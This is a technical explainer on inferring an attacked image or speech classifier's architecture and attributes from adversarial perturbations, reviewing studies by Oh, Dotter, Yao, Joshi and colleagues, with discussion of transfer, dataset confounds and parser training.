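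The cosines in the table above are tiny, so on this approximation a small step computed on one ResNet has 3% to 4% of its full effect on another, and 1% to 2% on VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. This fits the low transfer rates for small perturbations. The approximation breaks down for large perturbations, whose transfer Liu and colleagues explain differently. They found that the five networks' boundaries between right and wrong answers lay close together on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, so a long enough step in a suitable direction crosses all of them.

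The ResNets' gradients are more closely aligned with one another than with those of the other two networks, as they would be if architecture families left a trace. But the trace is faint. Compared value by value, the gradients of two ResNets differ almost as much as those of a ResNet and a VGG, since both pairs are nearly orthogonal. As with PGD's random starts, a parser would have to rely on texture or other shared statistics.

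### Recognising a family from its answers

Parsing depends on different designs computing recognisably different functions. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do by trying to infer a hidden network's attributes from its answers to chosen images. It used a classifier, called a metamodel, that takes those answers as input and predicts the attributes.

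Oh and colleagues worked mainly with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because a network for it trains in about five minutes. All their networks had two to four convolutional layers followed by two to four fully connected ones. They varied options such as the kernel size, the activation function, max-pooling, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the optimisation algorithm, the batch size and the portion of MNIST used for training. These options allow 18,144 combinations. They trained 10,000 networks with various random seeds and kept the 8,582 that reached 98% accuracy. They then added ensembles of networks that differed only in their seed, which brought the total to 11,282 models.

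The simplest metamodel predicts a hidden network's attributes from the probabilities the network gives to each digit when shown 100 ordinary digit images. Its accuracy averaged 73.4% over 12 attributes, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It detected max-pooling with 94.9% accuracy and identified which of four activation functions the network used with 80.6% accuracy.

A second method uses a single image designed to reveal an attribute. To detect max-pooling, for example, Oh and colleagues adjusted the image's pixels until the training networks with max-pooling tended to classify it as a 1 and those without as a 0. They then submitted it to a hidden network and inferred the attribute from the digit returned. One query identified max-pooling with 94.8% accuracy and kernel size (3 or 5) with 88.5%. When they combined designed images with a metamodel that takes the full output probabilities as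 input, average accuracy across attributes rose to 80.1%, with 99.5% for max-pooling and 97.7% for kernel size. Both attributes concern the network's spatial layout and should affect the texture of its input gradient.

In their standard test, Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel on 5,000 models and tested it on 1,000 others. The two sets were still not completely separate. A test network could share every attribute with a training network and differ only in its seed. And because they split the models after adding the ensembles, an ensemble could be in the test set while one of its members was in the training set.

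They also ran harder tests on hidden models with attribute values absent from training, measuring how much of the above-chance accuracy remained for the other attributes. The combined method kept 92.0% when the metamodel trained on networks with two or three convolutional layers and was tested on networks with four. It kept 80.7% when the number of fully connected layers was also new, and 70.0% in the worst case, where the optimisation algorithm and batch size were both new. A metamodel that had only memorised particular configurations should have lost much more accuracy.

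A second experiment tested whether the metamodel could identify architecture families, using 19 ready-made ImageNet networks from five families: ResNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values between layers), DenseNet and SqueezeNet (a family of small networks). In each trial, Oh and colleagues held out one network per family, trained the metamodel on the others and used it to predict the families of the five held-out networks. It was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the metamodel was tested on networks it had not been trained on, the result supports the idea that a family's members compute recognisably similar functions. However, all 19 networks came from one software library, so members of a family may share training choices as well as an architecture.

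In the same experiment, Oh and colleagues tested transfer within and between families by computing perturbations against all but one network of a family, then applying them to the remaining network and to the other families. Perturbations from ResNets made the held-out ResNet misclassify 87% of images and the VGGs 72%. Perturbations from VGGs made the held-out VGG misclassify 96% and the ResNets 57%. The networks already misclassified about 30% of the clean images, so the differences in added error are proportionally larger than the differences between these totals.

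Knowing the family made attacks on a hidden network somewhat more effective. An attacker who computed perturbations against one network from each of the five families reached an average misclassification rate of 82.2%. Concentrating on the family that the metamodel predicted raised this to 85.7%, close to the 86.2% for an attacker who knew the true family. The benefit varied widely between families. When the attacker knew the true family, the rate rose from 75% to 87% for ResNet but only from 93% to 96% for VGG, and it fell from 70% to 64% for SqueezeNet. The SqueezeNet family had only two members, so the attacker had just one network to work with.

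The 94.8% result is the most important one for parsing, but it doesn't settle whether a parser can infer the architecture. The metamodel uses up to 1,000 outputs taken directly from the hidden network, while a parser has only one perturbation, which an attack algorithm has already processed. The functions that networks compute differ by family, but that difference may not be preserved in the perturbation's pixels.

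### Easy transfer does not rule out parsing

Networks that are equally vulnerable to an attack can still differ in other detectable ways. In the ImageNet experiment by Oh and colleagues, perturbations from VGGs fooled VGGs with batch normalisation as often as they fooled a held-out VGG, 96% of the time. Yet the metamodel, which treated the two as separate families, was 94.8% accurate overall. Even if all its errors had involved these two families, it would have classified them correctly 87% of the time. The metamodel used the networks' answers, not perturbations, so this result does not show whether the perturbations themselves could tell the two families apart.

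The same can be true of gradients. Suppose that two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.9, far higher than any in the ImageNet table, and that their values are roughly normally distributed. Attacks should transfer easily between them. The signs of the two gradients nevertheless differ in a share of places equal to

$$\frac{\arccos(0.9)}{\pi} \approx 0.14,$$

which is about 440 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The two FGSM perturbations of that image differ in the same 440 places.

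A parser can use these traces only if they follow some pattern across images. If they fall at random, in different places for every image, someone with perturbations from both networks could see that they differ, but a parser gets only one and could not tell which network it came from.

Suppose that one network's gradients are slightly smoother, so that the signs of horizontal neighbours agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. A CIFAR-10 image has 2,976 such pairs. If the pairs are independent, the share that agrees varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A parser with a threshold of 51% would then identify the right network for roughly 86% of images. Changing as few as 30 well-placed signs can create this difference, and the two networks differ in 440. A real network's signs are not independent, so the 86% is only illustrative, but a systematic difference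 can be far too small to hinder transfer and still be large enough to detect.

Poor transfer doesn't guarantee that parsing will work. Two ResNets can have nearly perpendicular gradients because their weights differ, and those differences don't help a parser recognise a third model as a ResNet.

### Transfer and confusion among 27 variants

Yao and colleagues compared transfer and parsing on the ordinary versions of the 27 ResNet9 networks described earlier, which combine three kernel sizes, three activation functions and three sparsity levels. They computed PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 against each network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested them on all the others. They also trained a parser to identify which of the 27 combinations a perturbation came from, and recorded which combinations it confused.

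Attacks from networks with ReLU usually transferred poorly to networks with tanh or ELU, and the parser seldom mistook ReLU networks for either. Attacks transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, and the parser confused these networks most. Yao and colleagues conclude that the harder an attack is to transfer between networks, the easier it is to infer the source network's attributes. They also use this relation to defend a target network by changing its attributes so that they differ from the source's.

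To explain the relation, they measured the correlation between input gradients in two pairs of networks, one easy to transfer between and one hard. The networks in the easy pair both used ReLU and a kernel size of 3, but one was dense and the other had 37.5% of its weights removed. Their gradients were more strongly correlated than those of the hard pair, as gradient alignment predicts. However, two pairs picked to illustrate the extremes are not enough to establish how closely parsing errors follow alignment across all 27 networks.

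Pruning could also have produced part of the pattern. Yao and colleagues made their sparse networks by removing the smallest weights. If each sparse network started from its dense counterpart, it would have inherited many of that network's weights. Their gradients would then be similar because of this shared origin, rather than because sparsity has little effect on gradients in general. Comparing dense and sparse networks that were trained independently would distinguish between these explanations.

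Even so, easy transfer does not make parsing impossible. Correct predictions outnumbered errors for the 27 variants. In a larger experiment on all 135 networks, a parser given the exact PGD perturbation identified the right sparsity level 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Both parsers were tested on the same networks that their training data came from, so they may have recognised individual networks rather than sparsity itself. Either way, the perturbations differed enough to be told apart even though they transferred easily.

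### Attacks designed to transfer

An attacker who plans a transfer attack will probably use an algorithm built for it. MI-FGSM adds momentum to iterated FGSM, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu \, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\right).$$

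The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past total carries over. Momentum smooths out directions that change from step to step and often depend on details of one network. DMI-FGSM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing gradients, so that the attack can't rely on exact pixel positions. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum alone raised the success rate of ResNet-50 attacks on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, and on Inception-v3 from 17.7% to 37.4%.

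Yao and colleagues found that their parser was only slightly less accurate on transferable attacks. The drop should be much larger if these attacks worked by removing whatever is specific to the source network. On ResNet9 networks and CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the parser had the following accuracy, averaged over kernel size, activation function and sparsity.

| Attack | Exact perturbation | Estimated perturbation | Adversarial example only |
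|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.07% | 83.20% | 66.62% |
| MI-FGSM | 94.33% | 82.46% | 65.16% |
| DMI-FGSM | 90.93% | 81.90% | 62.65% |

Momentum lowered the parser's accuracy by less than one percentage point when the parser had the exact perturbation. Random resizing had a larger effect, and the error rate for DMI-FGSM was nearly double that for PGD. An increase is expected if some of the traces are patterns with a fixed position on the pixel grid, because resizing shifts the network's grid relative to the image's. But the parser kept most of its accuracy, so it must also have used traces that survive the shifting or that the resizing was too mild to remove.

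Parsing an attack can be harder when the source network resembles other networks on the parser's list, whether or not the attacker ever targets them. Yao and colleagues describe transfer attacks as harder to parse than other attacks, but submitting an image to a different network does not change its perturbation.

A parser might also do worse on only the ResNet attacks that fool a VGG than on the full batch. If gradient alignment varies from image to image, those attacks would tend to come from the images where the two models' gradients were most alike.

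## Choosing the victim models and attacks to learn from

Training a parser requires a large collection of perturbations with known victim models. Perturbations from real attacks don't come with this label, so the builder has to train or download a set of networks, attack each one on a set of clean images, and label every result with its victim model. The choice of networks, images and attacks limits what the parser can learn. The parser will use any difference between perturbations with different labels that helps it tell them apart, whether or not the difference comes from the architecture.

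### Three networks at MITRE

Dotter, Xie and colleagues made an early collection of this kind for *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021). They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 separately on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. AlexNet is a plain sequence of layers like VGG, but has fewer layers. All the networks started from random weights, which avoided differences that pretraining on other data might have introduced.

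They attacked the networks with FGSM, CW and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the network's prediction changes. Like CW, it looks for a small perturbation rather than one of a fixed size. They ran FGSM and DeepFool in both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions, with three settings for each. They then dropped every dataset that failed to fool the original network, reasoning that nobody would worry about an ineffective attack in practice, but they did not filter individual images.

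Their classifier had six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It took the attacked image as input, not the perturbation, and predicted which of the three networks the attack had targeted, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. They trained it on attacked versions of the standard training images and tested it on attacked versions of the standard test images, so the two sets shared no underlying clean images.

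| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CW, $\ell_2$ | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool, $\ell_2$ | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| FGSM, $\ell_2$ | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.83 | 0.99 |

These are their best results, with one setting per attack. They left the gap between the two datasets for later work. A likely reason for the gap is that most of an MNIST image is black, so any brightening of the background is part of the perturbation and the classifier can detect it directly. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, the texture hides the perturbation.

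Dotter and colleagues worried that the classifier might be responding only to the size of the perturbation, which varies from image to image with CW and DeepFool. They sorted the attacked images into ranges by perturbation size and tried to repeat the attribution within each range, but the ranges contained very unequal numbers of images from the different classes, so they drew no conclusion. The imbalance is itself a concern, because if most of the images in a range come from one class, size alone could help a classifier predict the class. They do not specify whether the classes in this check were networks or attack algorithms.

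Another of their experiments confirms that such a classifier can respond to perturbation size. The task was to identify which of three limits, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.2, an $\ell_\infty$ FGSM attack had used. Accuracy was 67% to 70% on CIFAR-10 but 32% on MNIST, no better than guessing. A sixfold difference in size should be easy to see on MNIST's black background, so the MNIST classifier probably failed to train properly, and its result is poor evidence that size doesn't matter.

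The study seems to have used only one network of each design per dataset. Its results therefore show that a classifier can distinguish three particular networks, which differ in depth and layout, among other things. Dotter and colleagues expected their method to fail if an attacker used several networks together to compute one perturbation.

Two years later, Yao and colleagues wrote that "None of the prior works" had investigated whether adversarial examples reveal attributes of the victim model. They do not cite the MITRE study, which had already investigated this for architecture. They added a much larger collection and tried to recover separate attributes such as kernel size and activation function.

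### A grid of 135 victim models

Yao and colleagues chose five architectures (ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13) and built each one with every combination of the other attributes:

$$5 \text{ architectures} \times 3 \text{ kernel sizes} \times 3 \text{ activation functions} \times 3 \text{ sparsity levels} = 135.$$

The kernel sizes are 3, 5 and 7; the activation functions are ReLU, tanh and ELU; and the sparsity levels are 0%, 37.5% and 62.5%. They trained all 135 networks on CIFAR-10 and another 135 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they trained only the 27 variants of ResNet18, so those networks can't be used to test whether a parser recognises architectures.

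The grid's advantage over a handful of ready-made networks is that each architecture occurs equally often with each kernel size, activation function and sparsity level, so none of these gives any clue to the architecture. If every VGG instead used small filters and every ResNet large ones, a parser could answer "VGG" after detecting only the filter size. The training recipe gives no clue either, because all the networks for a dataset used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, that meant stochastic gradient descent with batches of 256 images for 75 passes.

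However, most of the networks are unusual. ResNet and VGG normally use ReLU and 3-by-3 filters, with no weights removed, but only five of the 135 networks do. An attacker who downloads a model is much more likely to get one of those five than a VGG13 with tanh, 7-by-7 filters and most of its weights removed. The grid also contains 81 ResNets and 54 VGGs, so a parser that always predicted "ResNet" would be right about the family 60% of the time. Finally, the grid has only one network for each combination, which matters because the parser is trained and tested on the same 135 networks.

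The seven attack algorithms make ten attacks, since PGD, AutoAttack and Square each have an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_2$ version. Running all ten on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against 135 networks gives 13.5 million adversarial examples at one strength per attack. Most of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks use perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. PGD takes ten steps, CW takes up to 50, and Square uses up to 5,000 queries per image. NES and ZO-signSGD use ten queries for each gradient estimate and up to 500 iterations.

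All the clean images come from the test portion of each dataset, which the victim models did not see in training. Dotter and colleagues instead trained their classifier on attacks against the standard training images, which their victim models had presumably learned from. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so attacks such as CW and DeepFool may need larger perturbations to change the predictions for those images. A parser would then learn from perturbations somewhat unlike those it is tested on, and unlike most that an investigator will find, which would probably lower its accuracy.

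### Keeping each clean image on one side

Yao and colleagues split their data 80/20 between training and testing, and write that the two sets use different clean images. For CIFAR-10, this should mean 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. With one attack at one strength, the parser would have 1.08 million perturbations for training and 270,000 for testing.

The result would be quite different if someone generated all the adversarial examples first and then split them at random. Each clean image has 135 versions for every attack, one per network, and about 108 of them would go into the training data and 27 into the test data. The test data might then contain the perturbation of a frog photograph from a dense ResNet9, while the training data contain the perturbation of the same photograph from a slightly sparser ResNet9. The gradients of two such networks can be strongly correlated,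 as the comparison of transfer and parsing showed. The parser could therefore match the test perturbation to its near-duplicate and copy the label, which would give the right architecture, kernel size and activation function without the parser learning anything general about ResNets. If it trained on several attacks, it could also match an FGSM perturbation to a PGD perturbation of the same photograph from the same network.

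The documentation of the published code does not specify which kind of split the programs perform. The README from the MSU OPTML Group, the Michigan State University research group behind the study, lists one script that assembles the data for each attack strength and another for mixed datasets, but does not describe how either divides the images. The written description is clear enough to take as the intended design, but anyone who reuses the code should confirm that the programs follow it. They can do this by saving the index of the clean image with every perturbation and checking that no index appears on both sides of the split.

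### A parallel from speech

*Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024), also funded by DARPA's RED programme, built a similar collection from sound recordings. Its four victim models identify speakers. Three are variants of ResNet34: a standard one, a lighter one, and one that also rescales frequency bands. The fourth, ECAPA-TDNN, has a very different design that applies filters along the time axis and uses attention to weight parts of the recording.

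They attacked all four models with FGSM, CW and two versions of PGD, using VoxCeleb2, a set of celebrity interviews and other recordings from YouTube. Keeping only the successful attacks left 127,261 altered recordings. A classifier, itself a light ResNet34, identified the right victim model for 72.28% of the test recordings, compared with 25% for guessing. Each row below gives the percentage of a victim's recordings that the classifier assigned to each model.

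| True victim | ECAPA-TDNN | Frequency-wise ResNet34 | Standard ResNet34 | Light ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Frequency-wise ResNet34 | 2.9 | 59.5 | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| Standard ResNet34 | 1.5 | 19.3 | 54.7 | 24.5 |
| Light ResNet34 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 81.1 |

Most of the classifier's errors confuse one ResNet34 variant with another. If the three variants counted as one class, it would be right about 96.5% of the time. Joshi and colleagues suspect that ECAPA-TDNN stands out because its architecture is so different from the others. The results fit that explanation and suggest that victim models leave traces in more than just images. But the collection has only one ECAPA-TDNN, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that particular network rather than its architecture. Telling the two explanations apart would require a second, separately trained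 ECAPA-TDNN.

### What can stand in for architecture

Even when the labels are balanced, the data can contain differences between victim models that are unrelated to their architecture. The main ones are perturbation size, model accuracy, image preprocessing, and the selection of successful attacks.

Size is easiest to control when the attack has a fixed limit. FGSM always uses its full allowance, so its perturbations have almost the same size on every network. PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit usually ends at that limit too. With CW and DeepFool, the size depends on how far the image is from the network's nearest class boundary. If $f$ is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, a linear approximation gives this distance as

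$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2}.$$

The distance is a property of the victim model, but training can change it without changing the architecture. A parser that recognises VGG by its small perturbations would therefore fail on a VGG trained to be more robust.

Dividing each perturbation by its length removes the difference in size if the parser takes perturbations rather than whole images. It does not remove every trace of size in rounded data, because a small perturbation has only a few distinct values, even after rescaling. Matching the sizes is safer. The builder sorts the perturbations into narrow size ranges, as Dotter and colleagues did, and then discards the surplus so that each model has the same number in each range. If a range holds 3,000 perturbations from AlexNet, 1,000 from VGG16 and 500 from ResNet50, 500 of each remain. This leaves less data, but it removes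 the imbalance that made Dotter and colleagues' check inconclusive.

A test that takes less work is to train a second classifier using only the length of the perturbation. If it identified the right network for half of the CW attacks on CIFAR-10, it would match the 0.50 in the MITRE results, and we would have no reason to think the larger classifier was using anything else. The same test works for other suspected clues, such as the average colour of the image.

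The victim models in the grid vary widely in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 classifies about 95% of test images correctly with ReLU and 3-by-3 filters, but only 81% to 85% with tanh and 7-by-7 filters. On CIFAR-100, the same two configurations reach 74% to 76% and 51% to 57%. A parser that appears to detect tanh may therefore be partly detecting low accuracy.

When the victim network already misclassifies a clean image, the untargeted CW objective is smallest at $\delta = 0$, which is an empty perturbation. The dense ResNet18 with ReLU and 3-by-3 filters misclassifies 5.3% of clean images, and the dense one with tanh and 7-by-7 filters misclassifies 18.7%. The tanh network would therefore yield empty perturbations about 3.5 times as often, and a parser could use this difference to help tell the networks apart, even though an empty perturbation contains no texture.

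Accuracy is a much weaker clue to the architecture itself. Averaged over the 27 variants of each architecture, it ranges only from about 88.5% for VGG11 to 90.7% for ResNet9. The three ResNets together average about 90%, and the two VGGs slightly less. The problem is serious for inferring activation functions (about 92% accuracy for ReLU and 88% for tanh) but mild for telling ResNets from VGGs, at least on CIFAR-10.

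One remedy is to attack only images that every victim model classifies correctly, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did for their transfer experiments with five networks. With 135 networks, this would leave mostly easy images. Alternatively, the builder can compare networks of nearly equal accuracy, some of which are already in the grid. With ReLU and 7-by-7 filters, the ResNet20s reach 90.9% to 91.8% and the VGG13s 91.0% to 91.2%. If a parser separates these as well as it separates the rest, it does not rely on accuracy. A builder who trains new networks can also stop some of them early, so that each architecture appears at several accuracies.

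Preprocessing becomes a problem when the networks come from different sources. Some networks take colour values between 0 and 1, others take values divided by their standard deviation (typically about a quarter of the range), and common versions of Inception take values between −1 and 1. If the builder applies a limit of 8/255 after this rescaling, each colour value can change by 8 steps out of 255 in the first case, about 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The parser could then identify Inception from the size of the change alone. Differences in input resolution can also reveal which network was attacked, as can saving one network's images as JPEG and another's as PNG.

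To avoid this, the builder can treat rescaling as the first layer of each network, so that every attack works on the same original pixel values and has the same limit. The builder should then round all the results the same way and save them in the same file format. This problem was less of a concern for Dotter and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, because they trained their own networks on common datasets.

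Keeping only successful attacks changes which clean images appear under each label. Suppose attacks on a VGG often fail for pictures of trucks, while attacks on a ResNet nearly always succeed. After filtering, a truck is more likely to have the label "ResNet", and a parser that sees the whole image can use the truck as evidence. Splitting the data by clean image doesn't help, since there are trucks on both sides of the split.

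The filter can also make the classes unequal. In the collection by Joshi and colleagues, the light ResNet34 has about 16% more recordings than the frequency-wise one. The light model was also the weakest of the four on the related task of checking whether two recordings have the same speaker. Its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 1.59% on the original VoxCeleb1 test, compared with 0.62% to 0.73% for the others. The classifier mistook the standard ResNet34 for the light one twice as often as the reverse. The light model's larger class may have contributed, but a 16% difference is too small to explain much of this.

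The strictest control is to keep a clean image only if the attack succeeded on every network, so that the same images appear under every label. This discards more images as the collection grows. If each attack succeeded 99% of the time, independently, only $0.99^{135}$, or 26%, of the images would remain in a grid of 135. Real failures tend to fall on the same images, so the loss would be smaller, but the remaining images would still be the easiest to attack. A milder rule is to take the same number of successful attacks on each image from each architecture, and to drop the image if any architecture has too few. Yao and colleagues describe no filter. Without one, the images stay balanced, but the adversarial examples include failed attacks and images that the network misclassified from the start.

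Which of these is most realistic depends on how the investigator obtains the images. An attacker who runs PGD directly on the target may discard the failures, in which case keeping only successful images matches what the investigator would see. In a transfer attack, the attacker cares whether the image fools the target, and an image that fools the victim model may not. A collection meant for transfer attacks should therefore also include target models and record which of them each perturbation fooled.

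## Recovering the perturbation and training the parser

Training a parser on perturbations labelled with their victim models is ordinary supervised classification. Using the parser is harder because it works best on the perturbation itself, $\delta = x' - x$, and an investigator usually has only the altered image $x'$, not the clean image $x$. Yao and colleagues therefore trained two networks, a perturbation estimator that estimates $\delta$ from $x'$ and a parser that predicts the victim model's attributes from that estimate.

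### A small parser with four outputs

The parser has four convolutional layers with 64 channels each, a fully connected layer of 128 units, and one output layer, or head, for each attribute. It has about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 11 million for a ResNet18. In the first version of their paper, Yao and colleagues say they made the parser simple and unlike the victim models to see whether parsing is feasible even with a simple network and, as a precaution, to avoid any bias that the parser's own attributes might introduce into its predictions. In their speech study, Joshi and colleagues instead used a classifier with the same light ResNet34 design as one of the victims.

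Yao and colleagues also tried a parser without convolutions, with two fully connected hidden layers of 128 units. It did much worse than the convolutional parser, despite having nearly three times as many parameters. We would expect this if the traces are textures, because a convolutional filter detects the same pattern anywhere in the image, while a fully connected layer has to learn the pattern separately at each position.

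The four heads share all the layers before them. The architecture head outputs five probabilities, and the heads for kernel size, activation function and sparsity output three each. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(h(z;\phi_{\mathrm{rep}},\phi_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $z$ is the parser's input, $\phi_{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the shared weights, $\phi_i$ is the weights of head $i$, $h$ is that head's probabilities, and $y_i$ is the correct value of attribute $i$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The cross-entropy $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to the correct value, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A parser that assigns equal probability to every value of each attribute has a loss of $\ln 5 + 3 \ln 3 \approx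 4.9$. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 each to the correct architecture, kernel size and activation function, and 0.6 to the correct sparsity, the loss is about 0.83.

Adding up the four losses gives each attribute the same weight in training. It also lets the parser predict combinations of attributes that were missing from its training data. A single head with 135 outputs, one for each victim model, could not do this because it would have no output for a new combination.

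The parser trains for 100 passes through the data in batches of 256, using stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve.

### Estimating the missing perturbation

Sometimes the investigator can find the clean image, for instance if the attacker took it from a public dataset. It must be the same version the attacker started from, because otherwise subtracting the two images mixes differences in crop, size or compression into the recovered perturbation.

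Without the clean image, the investigator has to separate the perturbation from the photograph. This is partly possible because photographs are somewhat predictable. Neighbouring pixels in a sky or a painted wall have nearly the same colour, so rapid variation there probably comes from the attack. Fur and grass also vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, so the perturbation is harder to separate there.

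Yao and colleagues use DnCNN, a convolutional network designed to remove noise from photographs, as the estimator. Its output $g_\psi(x')$ has the same size as the image, and $\psi$ stands for its weights. They train the estimator and the parser together by minimising

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\ell_{\mathrm{MAE}}\big(g_\psi(x'),\, x'-x\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(h(g_\psi(x');\phi_{\mathrm{rep}},\phi_i),\, y_i\big).$$

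The first term compares the estimate with the true perturbation using the mean absolute error, $\ell_{\mathrm{MAE}}$, which is the average size of the difference per colour value. This requires the clean images, but only during training, when the builder has them. The second term is the same parser loss as before, with the estimate as input. The constant $\beta$, which Yao and colleagues set to 1, weights the first term.

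Training has three stages:

1. The parser trains alone for 100 passes, as described above.
2. The estimator starts from a DnCNN that has already learned to remove perturbations, and trains for 20 passes on the first term only.
3. Both networks train together on the full loss for 50 passes.

The first two stages give each network a reasonable starting point. Without them, the parser would begin by learning from estimates that contain almost no information about the perturbation. The third stage lets the parser adapt to the estimator's errors, which it would not encounter if it trained only on true perturbations.

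The third stage also lets the parser's loss change the estimator. The starting DnCNN comes from *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. That paper reports that a network trained only to denoise can reach a low reconstruction error and still lose the properties of the perturbation that affect classification. It proposes a better method, but according to the MSU OPTML Group's README, the parsing code uses the network trained only to denoise. The parser's loss in the third stage therefore has to make up for what denoising misses.

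With $\beta = 1$, the parser's loss probably dominates. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an estimator that outputs zero everywhere has a mean absolute error of at most $8/255 \approx 0.03$ on an attack with that limit, while the parser's loss can be a hundred times larger. Any distortion of the estimate that lowers the parser's loss by more than 0.03 is therefore worthwhile, even if the estimate becomes no closer to the true perturbation than a blank image. The output is best understood as a version of the image useful for parsing. Someone who wants the perturbation for another purpose, such as restoring the clean photograph, should check the error directly or use a larger $\beta$.

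The estimator cannot add information about the victim model, because it computes its output from the altered image alone. A sufficiently capable parser could learn the same computation. Any gain in accuracy must come from making the traces easier to learn, either because the clean images provide extra guidance during training or because DnCNN adds many layers to a very small parser. Training the combined network from scratch on only the parser's loss, and measuring the drop in accuracy, would help separate the two explanations.

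### Accuracy from three kinds of input

Yao and colleagues compared the altered image, the estimated perturbation and the true perturbation as inputs to the parser. They used the 27 ResNet9 networks on CIFAR-10, so the parser had to predict three attributes with three options each, and guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three attributes. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ attacks other than CW, which uses $c = 1$.

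| Attack | Altered image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 53.42% | 82.58% | 99.64% |
| CW | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | 74.78% | 91.09% | 97.48% |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | 56.26% | 86.89% | 99.95% |
| NES | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| ZO-signSGD | 42.48% | 61.20% | 84.87% |
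| Square, $\ell_\infty$ | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |
| Square, $\ell_2$ | 36.21% | 42.30% | 44.05% |

Each row gives results for parsers trained and tested on that one attack, with new test images but the same 27 networks. An investigator who doesn't know the attack should not expect to match these figures.

In the CW row, a parser given the altered image does barely better than guessing, while one given the true perturbation is nearly always right. The altered image contains the perturbation and therefore the same traces, but the small parser cannot detect them under the photograph. Using the estimator to separate the perturbation from the photograph closes a little under half of the gap.

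On Square, the parser does almost as well with the estimated perturbation as with the true one, but its accuracy is not far above chance with either. A denoising network should find Square's uniform blocks easily. Because those blocks depend only weakly on the victim model, a better estimator would not help an investigator.

More surprisingly, the parser reaches 83% to 85% accuracy on NES and ZO-signSGD with the true perturbation, even though both attacks rely on very noisy gradient estimates. So enough of the gradient must accumulate over the attack's steps for the parser to detect it. Accuracy falls to about 60% with estimated perturbations, so both the noise in these attacks and the estimator's errors affect accuracy.

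Estimating the perturbation reduces accuracy least for FGSM, apart from Square, where accuracy is low to begin with. Nearly all of FGSM's changes are $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the estimator only has to get the sign right. If its errors in predicting the clean colour values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 steps out of 255, it would identify the sign of an 8-step change 84% of the time and that of a 4-step change 69% of the time.

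This would explain why larger perturbations are easier to parse from an image. As the FGSM limit rises from 4/255 to 16/255, the parser's accuracy rises from 60.13% to 90.16% on altered images and from 85.25% to 96.43% on estimated perturbations. On true perturbations, it stays between 96.8% and 97.0%. Larger FGSM perturbations therefore contain about as much evidence as smaller ones, but the evidence is easier to separate from the photograph.

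Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that accuracy improves with attack strength, but their PGD results don't quite fit. When the perturbation limit rises from 12/255 to 16/255, accuracy falls from 94.91% to 91.28% with the true perturbation and from 89.73% to 86.95% with the estimate. One possible reason is the step size, which was 2/255 for both limits and so was smaller relative to the larger limit. In a separate experiment at 8/255, increasing the step from 1/255 to 2.5/255 raised accuracy from 95.07% to 96.17%. That change is too small to explain the whole drop, but it means the comparison between limits doesn't isolate the effect of attack strength.

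The pattern across inputs mostly holds for other victim models. For PGD with a limit of 8/255, the parser's accuracy is between 90% and 98% with the true perturbation and between 79% and 89% with the estimated one. These ranges cover the other four architectures on CIFAR-10, ResNet9 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

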